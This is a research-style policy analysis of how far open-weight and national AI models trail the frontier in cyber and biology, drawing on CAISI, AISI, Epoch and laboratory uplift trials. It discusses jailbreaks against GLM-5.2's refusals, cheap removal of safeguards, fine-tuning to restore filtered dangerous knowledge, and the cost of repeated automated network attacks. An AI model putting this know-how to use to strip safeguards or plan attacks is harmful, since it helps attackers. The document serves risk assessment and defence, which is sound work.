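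Eight months, CAISI's figure, is the better estimate of V4's overall lag. CAISI has reason to welcome a long Chinese lag, which could have influenced its choice of tests, because NIST describes CAISI as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI, and CAISI's job includes assessing international competition. But CAISI committed to the full set of benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI also ran V4 on its own rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out a faulty setup. The evidence on cyber capabilities is thin, since only one of the nine benchmarks tests hacking and CAISI estimated V4's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

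### Cyber lags for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June 2026, scored cyber capability separately. It found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. In cyber, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of a little over four months. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for coding when it came out, but found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

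The cyber score drew on two current benchmarks and two older ones. In ExploitBench, a model gets a vulnerable copy of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On the hacking exercises in CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, GPT-5.5 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. With a four-month lag in cyber, GLM-5.2 therefore scored far below the models of that spring.

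The British institute reached nearly the same answer with its own tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a vulnerability, breaking into a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with ten years or more in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

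GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4 was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it, although Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, places it between Opus 4.5 and the older GPT-5. The upper end of AISI's headline figure of four to seven months comes from its cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5.

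Two institutes using separate sets of tasks matched GLM-5.2 to the same model, which is fairly strong evidence for the match. AISI got the same matches when it repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. The evidence is weakest for expert work, because eight tasks are too few to distinguish models of similar ability.

AISI says the gap has narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. It made those measurements internally, and the 2026 figure is based on only two models. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

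An earlier CAISI evaluation shows that cyber is not always a relative strength of lagging models. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, but did not estimate its lag in months. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the model solved 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 46.9% for Anthropic's Opus 4. On CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting known security holes, it scored 50.5%, against roughly 66% for both GPT-5 and Opus 4. Opus 4 came out in May, so Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five months behind on these tasks. On CAISI's mathematics and science tests, however, it looked almost current, and it beat Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions by 83.8% to 78.8%.

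### Independent estimates for open models

The best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch compared the models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for error, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher. The average gap was 8 index points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

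Epoch's earlier estimates of the lag vary with the method used. In late 2024, TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported Epoch's estimate that open models were about a year behind. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. A year later Epoch AI, now using its index, put the average lag at three months. Open models may well have narrowed the gap during 2025, but the new average went back to January 2023 and included the period of the older estimate, so part of the drop must come from the change of method.

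For cyber alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, in October 2026. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, instead measured offensive cyber skills by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. It worked with ten security professionals and used 291 tasks. It found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

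| Source | Follower | What the tests cover | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains, some tests held out | About 8 |
| DeepSeek's own benchmarks, compared by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks the developer chose | About 2 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General capability | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 |
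| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 on the strict rule |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Open models | Offensive cyber | 5.7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in estimates comes from who chose the tests and whether developers could train for them. Epoch says its index may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so is not a neutral judge of its competitors, thinks open models can look strong but generalise less well to new problems.

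Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym by Z.ai's figures, ahead of the leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That would mean no lag at all. However, CyberGym tests only whether a model can find known security vulnerabilities, which is one part of an attack, and a model's training data may already include information about them. Epoch's broader index is a better basis for judging GLM-5.3's cyber ability than a single benchmark result reported by its developer. Kimi K3 had a similar reception a month earlier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted its success in a front-end coding test with the usual estimates of a 6-to-12-month lag, but the British and American institutes then found it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber ability.

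A model's lag also depends on how the months are counted, even when everyone agrees on the scores. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, just above GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), from November 2025. If we count from the release of the model it matched, as CAISI did for V4, Kimi K2.6 was about eight and a half months behind. It was five months behind if we count from the day the frontier moved past its level, and take that to be the release of Gemini 3 Pro. Neither count is wrong, but lags from CAISI and Epoch can differ by months even when the scores are the same.

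The true frontier may be further ahead than the published lags suggest. These studies can compare followers only with models available for testing, and Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable ones.

Elicitation can change a model's score by more than the lag does. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex could complete tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. That difference is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured of one doubling every 5.7 months. A tester who gave the frontier model a large budget and the lagging model a small one could double the apparent lag.

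Both institutes gave all the models in a comparison the same budget, but equal budgets don't guarantee equal elicitation. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on mathematics without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends, the model's scores fell by 5 to 10%. On a test where a model normally scores 96%, a fall to 91% cuts its odds of a correct answer by more than half. In its capability tests, CAISI also switched off the American models' outer filters but left trained refusals in place in every model it tested. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. It would be sensible for people planning defences to treat four months as the more cautious figure for cyber and to allow that the real lag may be shorter.

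### What the figures mean for other countries' models

CAISI and AISI have given lags only for Chinese models, which are among the best open models in the world. This follows from how the institutes choose what to test. According to NIST, the American government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. AISI picked V4 and GLM-5.2 because each was a candidate for the strongest open model in cyber at its release. Neither institute's comparisons include a cyber lag for any national model.

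Even for the Chinese models, the evidence doesn't show how far they trail the frontier in biology. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it checked only whether the model would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. The nearest substitute is the general science benchmarks, where lagging models look closest to the frontier.

Epoch's general index includes a few older models from elsewhere. Abu Dhabi's Falcon-40B, released in May 2023, scored 103.5, while the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126.0. That gap of more than 22 points is nearly three times the average gap between the best open models and the frontier in early 2026. Mistral NeMo, a French model released in July 2024, scored 118.3, so on the strict rule it still hadn't matched GPT-4 after 16 months. Mistral is a private company and NeMo was a small model, so this isn't a fair measure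 of what France could build. But both cases suggest that a lag of four to eight months doesn't apply to national models in general.

Lags can be added together if each comparison uses the same ability scale. Suppose a country releases a model in October 2026 that is level with DeepSeek V4 Pro, then six months old. V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, released eight months before it. The national model is therefore about 14 months behind the frontier and can do roughly what GPT-5 could do in August 2025. For safety, the comparison with GPT-5 is more useful than the number of months, because testers can look up what they found when they examined GPT-5.

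Training compute alone is not enough to determine how far a model trails the frontier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴, both less than the larger Apertus model. Yet Apertus 1.5 came well behind other common open models in its external cyber test. Differences in data and training methods can evidently outweigh a moderate difference in compute.

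With fairly little testing, a government could get at least a rough estimate of how far its own model lags the frontier. Item response theory estimates the difficulty of each task, so a model can be scored without attempting all of them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the two institutes got a quick cyber score for Kimi K3 by using a single public benchmark with 41 tasks and accepting a wider margin of error. A small institute could run the same tasks on its national model and on two or three models whose ability is already known. It would learn roughly which older frontier model its own resembles in cyber, though a biological comparison would require tests with graded answers.

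## When a lagging model reaches a hazardous threshold

A lag is relative but a hazard is absolute, so a follower with a constant lag crosses a fixed threshold on a date that anyone can work out:

Follower's crossing date = frontier's crossing date + lag

Suppose the frontier passed a hazardous threshold in April 2026. A model four months behind would pass it in August 2026, and the national model in the earlier example, 14 months behind, would pass it in June 2027. The frontier would be far ahead by then, but the national model would still have the dangerous capability.

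Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, draws the same distinction for AI policy in general. Governments that want to track the frontier can concentrate on the few systems that need enormous computing clusters. Watching for a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, is harder because the cost of reaching any given level falls quickly once someone has reached it. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. National models tend to have small budgets, but a project that never increases its spending may still cross a threshold that only the richest companies can reach today.

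### What a lag takes off a model's ability

One way to express ability is as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a reliability of 80%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's narrow cyber tasks. If the frontier's horizon doubles every d months, a follower that is L months behind has this horizon:

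Follower's horizon = frontier's horizon × 2^(−L/d)

If the length of tasks that frontier models can handle doubles every four months, a model eight months behind can handle tasks a quarter as long. When the frontier reaches 12-hour tasks, that model can handle three-hour ones, and a skilled hacker can do a lot of damage in three hours. A model 14 months behind could handle tasks of just over an hour.

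Four months is a reasonable figure for the doubling time, though estimates have changed. In November 2025 AISI estimated eight months for cyber tasks. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0. Data on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit, imply about 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-off jump. AISI also had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the full length of the model's time horizon.

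The doubling time affects when a follower crosses a threshold only if the frontier hasn't already passed it. If the frontier handles 12-hour tasks and the danger begins at 48 hours, the frontier needs two more doublings, which take eight months at the recent pace and 16 at the older one. The follower reaches the threshold later, by the length of its lag.

The lag may change if a developer speeds up or runs out of money. The threshold may also rise as defenders improve. Toner thinks that defenders can, to some extent, use frontier models against attackers who have weaker ones. If better security doubled the length of the attack that a model had to manage, the model would reach the threshold about four months later at the recent pace of progress. But this would help only the organisations that improve their security.

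### A simulated attack on a company

The clearest example of a lagging model crossing a threshold comes from "The Last Ones", a cyber range built by Britain's AISI. The range simulates a company network with about 20 computers on four subnets. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run has a limit of 100 million tokens.

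The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, the model is not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that the attack can be completed.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack, in April 2026. The table compares that result with those of an earlier closed model and two open-weight followers, which AISI tested alone or with CAISI.

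| Model | Released or announced | Average steps, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested (closed) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the attack, on 7 April. Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that also completed it, 100 days later, on 16 July. That gap is close to what the formula gives with a cyber lag of four months. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which could be luck. Its average of 17 steps is closer to that of Opus 4.6, which was five months old when Kimi K3 was released.

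UK AISI and CAISI jointly concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directed it and gave it initial access. AISI had reached nearly the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier but had still reached the level of capability that had caused alarm three months earlier. Its safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of the attacks.

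A government that had relied on the June result for GLM-5.2 would also have been out of date a month later, when Kimi K3 came out and raised the best open model's average by six steps. GLM-5.2 had kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

An attacker could partly offset Kimi K3's 10% success rate by trying repeatedly. If runs were independent, 22 of them would give a 90% chance of at least one complete attack. AISI put the cost of a full GLM-5.2 run at about $46, so 22 runs at that price would cost about $1,000. An attacker with access to 100 similar small firms could also try each of them once.

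The same joint assessment also contains the best evidence for the opposing view, because Kimi K3 scored well below the strongest American models. Those models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. The best two completed the attack in six and seven runs out of ten. The difference was larger on ExploitBench, the test with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives average scores of 76.2% for the leading American models and 32.2% for Kimi K3. The highest level on that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models reached that level on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

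Kimi K3 had therefore crossed one plausible threshold, taking over a poorly defended network from the inside, but was well short of another, building a working attack on a widely used browser. The range result is more relevant to the safety of small firms and clinics, and the exploit result to organisations that install their updates and watch their networks. A government has to decide which of these harms it means by "hazardous" before the crossing-date formula can be useful.

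Capability can also jump without a new model release. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a later saved version of the same model) completed "The Last Ones" in six out of ten runs when AISI tested it, twice as many as before. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a range with industrial control systems that the first version had failed, in three out of ten runs. The date when the frontier itself crosses a threshold therefore depends on which version the testers were given and how often they require a model to succeed.

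The range may be too demanding a test for weaker national models because it requires a model to carry out the whole attack alone. Thirty-two steps in 20 hours average less than 40 minutes each. A model with a horizon of about an hour might manage many of the steps separately, with a human attacker connecting them. If that is enough to cause harm, the threshold is lower than a complete attack on the range, and lagging models reach it sooner.

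Developers can also delay crossing a threshold. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot said in October it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company plans to publish that model's weights as well, so the reduction will help only as long as users can't easily reverse it. A state could ask its own developer to make a similar reduction, but it would need a cyber test to check whether the reduction had worked.

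### Novices in a biology laboratory

The formula is harder to use in biology because nobody knows whether the frontier has crossed the threshold, or when. Developers began taking precautions in 2025 without being sure that it had. Toner notes that OpenAI's documentation for its Deep Research tool described the company's models as "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3.

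Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that Anthropic's own trials contributed to that decision. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues warn that earlier uplift studies often had only eight to ten participants.

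In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models of that generation helped novices in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models included Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 added near the end, all without their safety classifiers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose.

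The tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models hindered participants, but the results show no sign of a large benefit.

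The models probably helped somewhat with individual parts of the work. In the cell task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the model group finished about six days earlier. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). The internet group's success rate on those three was 6.6%, so the estimate implies a rate of about 9% with a model, or about 16% at the top of the range.

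The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is better evidence against a very large effect than against a small one.

Tests on a computer give a very different picture. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of biology problems as novices with only the internet (2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, the novices with models beat the experts. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested as an agent outperformed the median expert on three tasks that combined biology with software. One of OpenAI's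 2025 models also wrote scripts that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA successfully.

This is probably because the novices in the laboratory struggled both to get good answers and to recognise bad ones. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and 40% of the people who had access to them never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with university-level training could benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. AISI has reported internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no link between how much people used a model and how well they did on the cell task.

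There is little newer evidence. Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3 by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus, and graded the plans on 14 points that would matter in a laboratory. The participants did no laboratory work, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the results are not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. The trial by Hong and colleagues therefore remains the best evidence on what a novice could do in a laboratory with a model at the mid-2025 level.

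### Reaching the mid-2025 level later

If a national model reaches GPT-5's general level at the end of 2026, its government can take some reassurance from the laboratory trial. Participants could switch between the best models from three leading companies, while a user of the national model may have only that one. If the frontier models together gave novices at most a modest benefit, a single model at the same level will probably not give them much more.

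A model that gave a novice little help in 2025 could give the same person more in 2027, because people are getting better at using language models and other developers are building new tools around them. Models with equal general scores may still differ in biological ability, as the uneven lags of Chinese models show. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They did not test trained biologists or require participants to obtain materials and set up a laboratory.

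The developers' precautions show that companies with the best access to their own models could not rule out that the models would seriously help a novice. This is still a reason for caution about any model at the same level. But Anthropic took its precautions without knowing whether Opus 4 was hazardous, so a government shouldn't treat them as proof that it was. The laboratory trial makes it somewhat less likely that the danger came from novices.

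Anthropic could filter what users asked Opus 4, but a state that publishes its model's weights can't, so it has to resolve more of the doubt before release. In a post for METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's authors proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between, because a company can tighten a closed model's safeguards if a trial later finds a problem. He says this approach doesn't work for releases that nobody can reverse.

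A government can decide in advance what result would change its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives one possible reference point. Its forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the wet-lab trial found a fivefold improvement. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices much less than a fivefold improvement. A repeat with 2026 models could find a different result, which would apply to the national models of 2027 or 2028.

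### The window to prepare

Supporters of light checks can argue that if a frontier model shows a dangerous ability first, everyone gets a warning before weaker models have it. AISI calls this interval "preparation time", and Toner calls it an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to fix security holes, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or develop vaccines. A small country can read the British and American results and make these preparations without testing anything itself.

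This is a good argument about defence. The window for preparing defences closes when the first model with the ability becomes available without effective safeguards, and that model is unlikely to be a weak national one. For attacks like the one in "The Last Ones", the window began to close when Moonshot released Kimi K3. A country whose own model would reach that level only in June 2027 had about three months to prepare, not 14, and knowing its model's lag wouldn't have given it more time.

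For defending a country's networks, the lag of the best open-weight model matters much more than the lag of the government's own model, and the larger institutes already publish estimates of it. This weakens the usual reply that a government must know its own model's lag to make use of the warning from frontier tests. The reply is stronger when the government has to decide whether to release the national model. Frontier tests can show that models like GPT-5 or Mythos Preview have a certain ability, but not which of those models the national model resembles. The national model's lag also matters for defence if some attackers can use only that model.

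Toner worries that the window may sometimes be too short, because a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, or operators of critical infrastructure may take too long to improve their security. She is also pessimistic about society's chances if several dangers arrive within a few years. She limits her argument to misuse by people and excludes AI systems that escape human control, because societies have little experience of adapting to that.

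In biology, the warning can come late. Hong and colleagues began their trial in June 2025 and published the results almost eight months later, in February 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI matched to GPT-5, came out about two months after that. The best evidence about a given capability level therefore arrived only just before a close follower reached it. Governments have more time to read the results when a national model is 14 months behind, if somebody has run the relevant trial.

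A government can use the crossing-date formula to decide which release needs a full evaluation. Suppose a quick comparison puts its model's cyber lag at 14 months, give or take five. The first complete attack was in April 2026, so the model would reach the same level between January and November 2027. A version due in November 2026 would probably fall short, so a light check might be enough. The lag alone could not show whether a version due in March 2027 had crossed the threshold, so the government would have to test for the ability directly.

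## Fine-tuning and other gains after release

An institute usually tests an open-weight model in the form the developer plans to publish, but users can change it after release. Some remove the safeguards, which adds no ability but exposes what the model could already do. Others train it further, which can add knowledge or skill. Users can also get more out of the model without changing its weights, by giving it better tools, more computing time or more attempts. If any of this raises the model's ability much, a crossing date estimated from its lag at release will be later than the real one.

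### What refusals can hide

In its July 2026 assessment, CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its capabilities. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. But it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks that were less openly malicious. In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones.

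CAISI describes these results as a "lower bound" because it measured only what prompting could get out of the model. It did not test a copy with the refusals removed. That probably matters little for exploit development, since the model helped anyway. In biology, nobody can tell from these results whether the model could have given good answers to the questions it refused.

Fine-tuning can greatly raise a model's score on a test for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure what the model knew. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology beat the human experts' score of about 20%.

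Removing refusals also takes little effort or money. Steph Guerra leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research organisation RAND. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she says her team tested several near-frontier open-weight models and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, and its main concern is highly motivated attackers.

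But users don't need the skill if they can download a model that somebody else has already altered. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports one programmer's claim that people had used his software to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Most of those downloads probably have nothing to do with weapons. Still, a national model that became popular would be unlikely to keep its refusals for long.

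Weak safeguards also have legitimate uses. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face turned to open-weight models while investigating an attack by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its work as hacking.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI assumed that the attacker had good engineers, specialist data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more. This attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI made a version that almost never refused, then trained it in biology with a web browser and, separately, in hacking with 264 practice challenges.

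OpenAI mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, its closed model. It had judged o3 to be below "High", its term for the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight rivals that it had not fine-tuned. The table shows the results on OpenAI's own four biology tests.

| What the test covers | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
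|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

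OpenAI concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without browsing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the fine-tuned versions had not reached "High" in biology, chemistry or cyber. Although OpenAI was judging its own release, the comparison with open models was biased against OpenAI.

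The extra training made little difference on cyber tasks. The fine-tuned model scored slightly higher on professional-level hacking challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. On OpenAI's five cyber ranges, every model failed completely unless it got hints.

The two results differ because most of the biology gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original gpt-oss had never refused OpenAI's cyber tasks and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed those tasks for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools or stopping too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those skills, so more practice at hacking didn't add much.

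A national model may have more room to improve. Apertus 1.5, for example, struggles with structured output, a general weakness that further training might fix. A developer with a small budget is more likely to have left such weaknesses in its model. OpenAI's result is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning would do little for a model that has had much less training.

Evidence from chemistry suggests larger gains. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) report in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that further training closed about 40% of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model in hazardous chemistry, and that the gain grew with the strength of the frontier model. If this holds more widely, the same released weights could become more dangerous as the frontier advances, and a test done at release would go out of date.

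### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous material, so that removing its refusals would expose much less. A mild version of this had little effect on gpt-oss. OpenAI roughly halved several of its biology datasets, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction.

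In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training data more strictly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, they first removed documents containing terms from a long list of biological keywords, about 8% of the main training set. In a gentler version, a second program restored harmless documents that the keyword filter had removed from the data for the final stage of training.

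O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the models judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

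O'Brien and colleagues also found the filtered models resistant to fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. AISI, which took part in the research, says filtering can be more than ten times as effective against such fine-tuning as defences added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid the defences that O'Brien and colleagues had added to other models after training. This is useful for a national model, because ministries and companies will want to adapt it to their own work.

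But a defence can be ten times better than the alternatives and still be cheap to defeat. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model, which is not true of every attacker.

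Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. Some of the other defences prevented this, but none worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The practical harm may be limited, because a person who can find the right passage could also read it without the model.

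### AISI's test of filtering in biological models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from AISI, ran a similar experiment on protein language models. These models learn from amino acid sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, and researchers use them to predict how proteins behave. They are usually open-weight, and their most common safeguard is filtering the training data. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on versions that left out various groups of viral proteins.

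The filtering worked, and it had more effect on larger models. One test was predicting how mutations change a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins (95% interval 13 to 60), but 99% as much on other proteins. Most of the loss was in one family, the retroviruses, so the average overstates the filter's effect on viruses in general.

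Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. This restored nearly all the lost performance and cost no more than about $80 for the largest model. Training that model originally took about 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Restoring the ability took at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.5% as much.

Even training on permitted data restored some of the ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins eliminated 63% of its original shortfall in predicting viral mutations. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. But a harmless project in a neighbouring field can evidently restore some of the ability that filtering removed.

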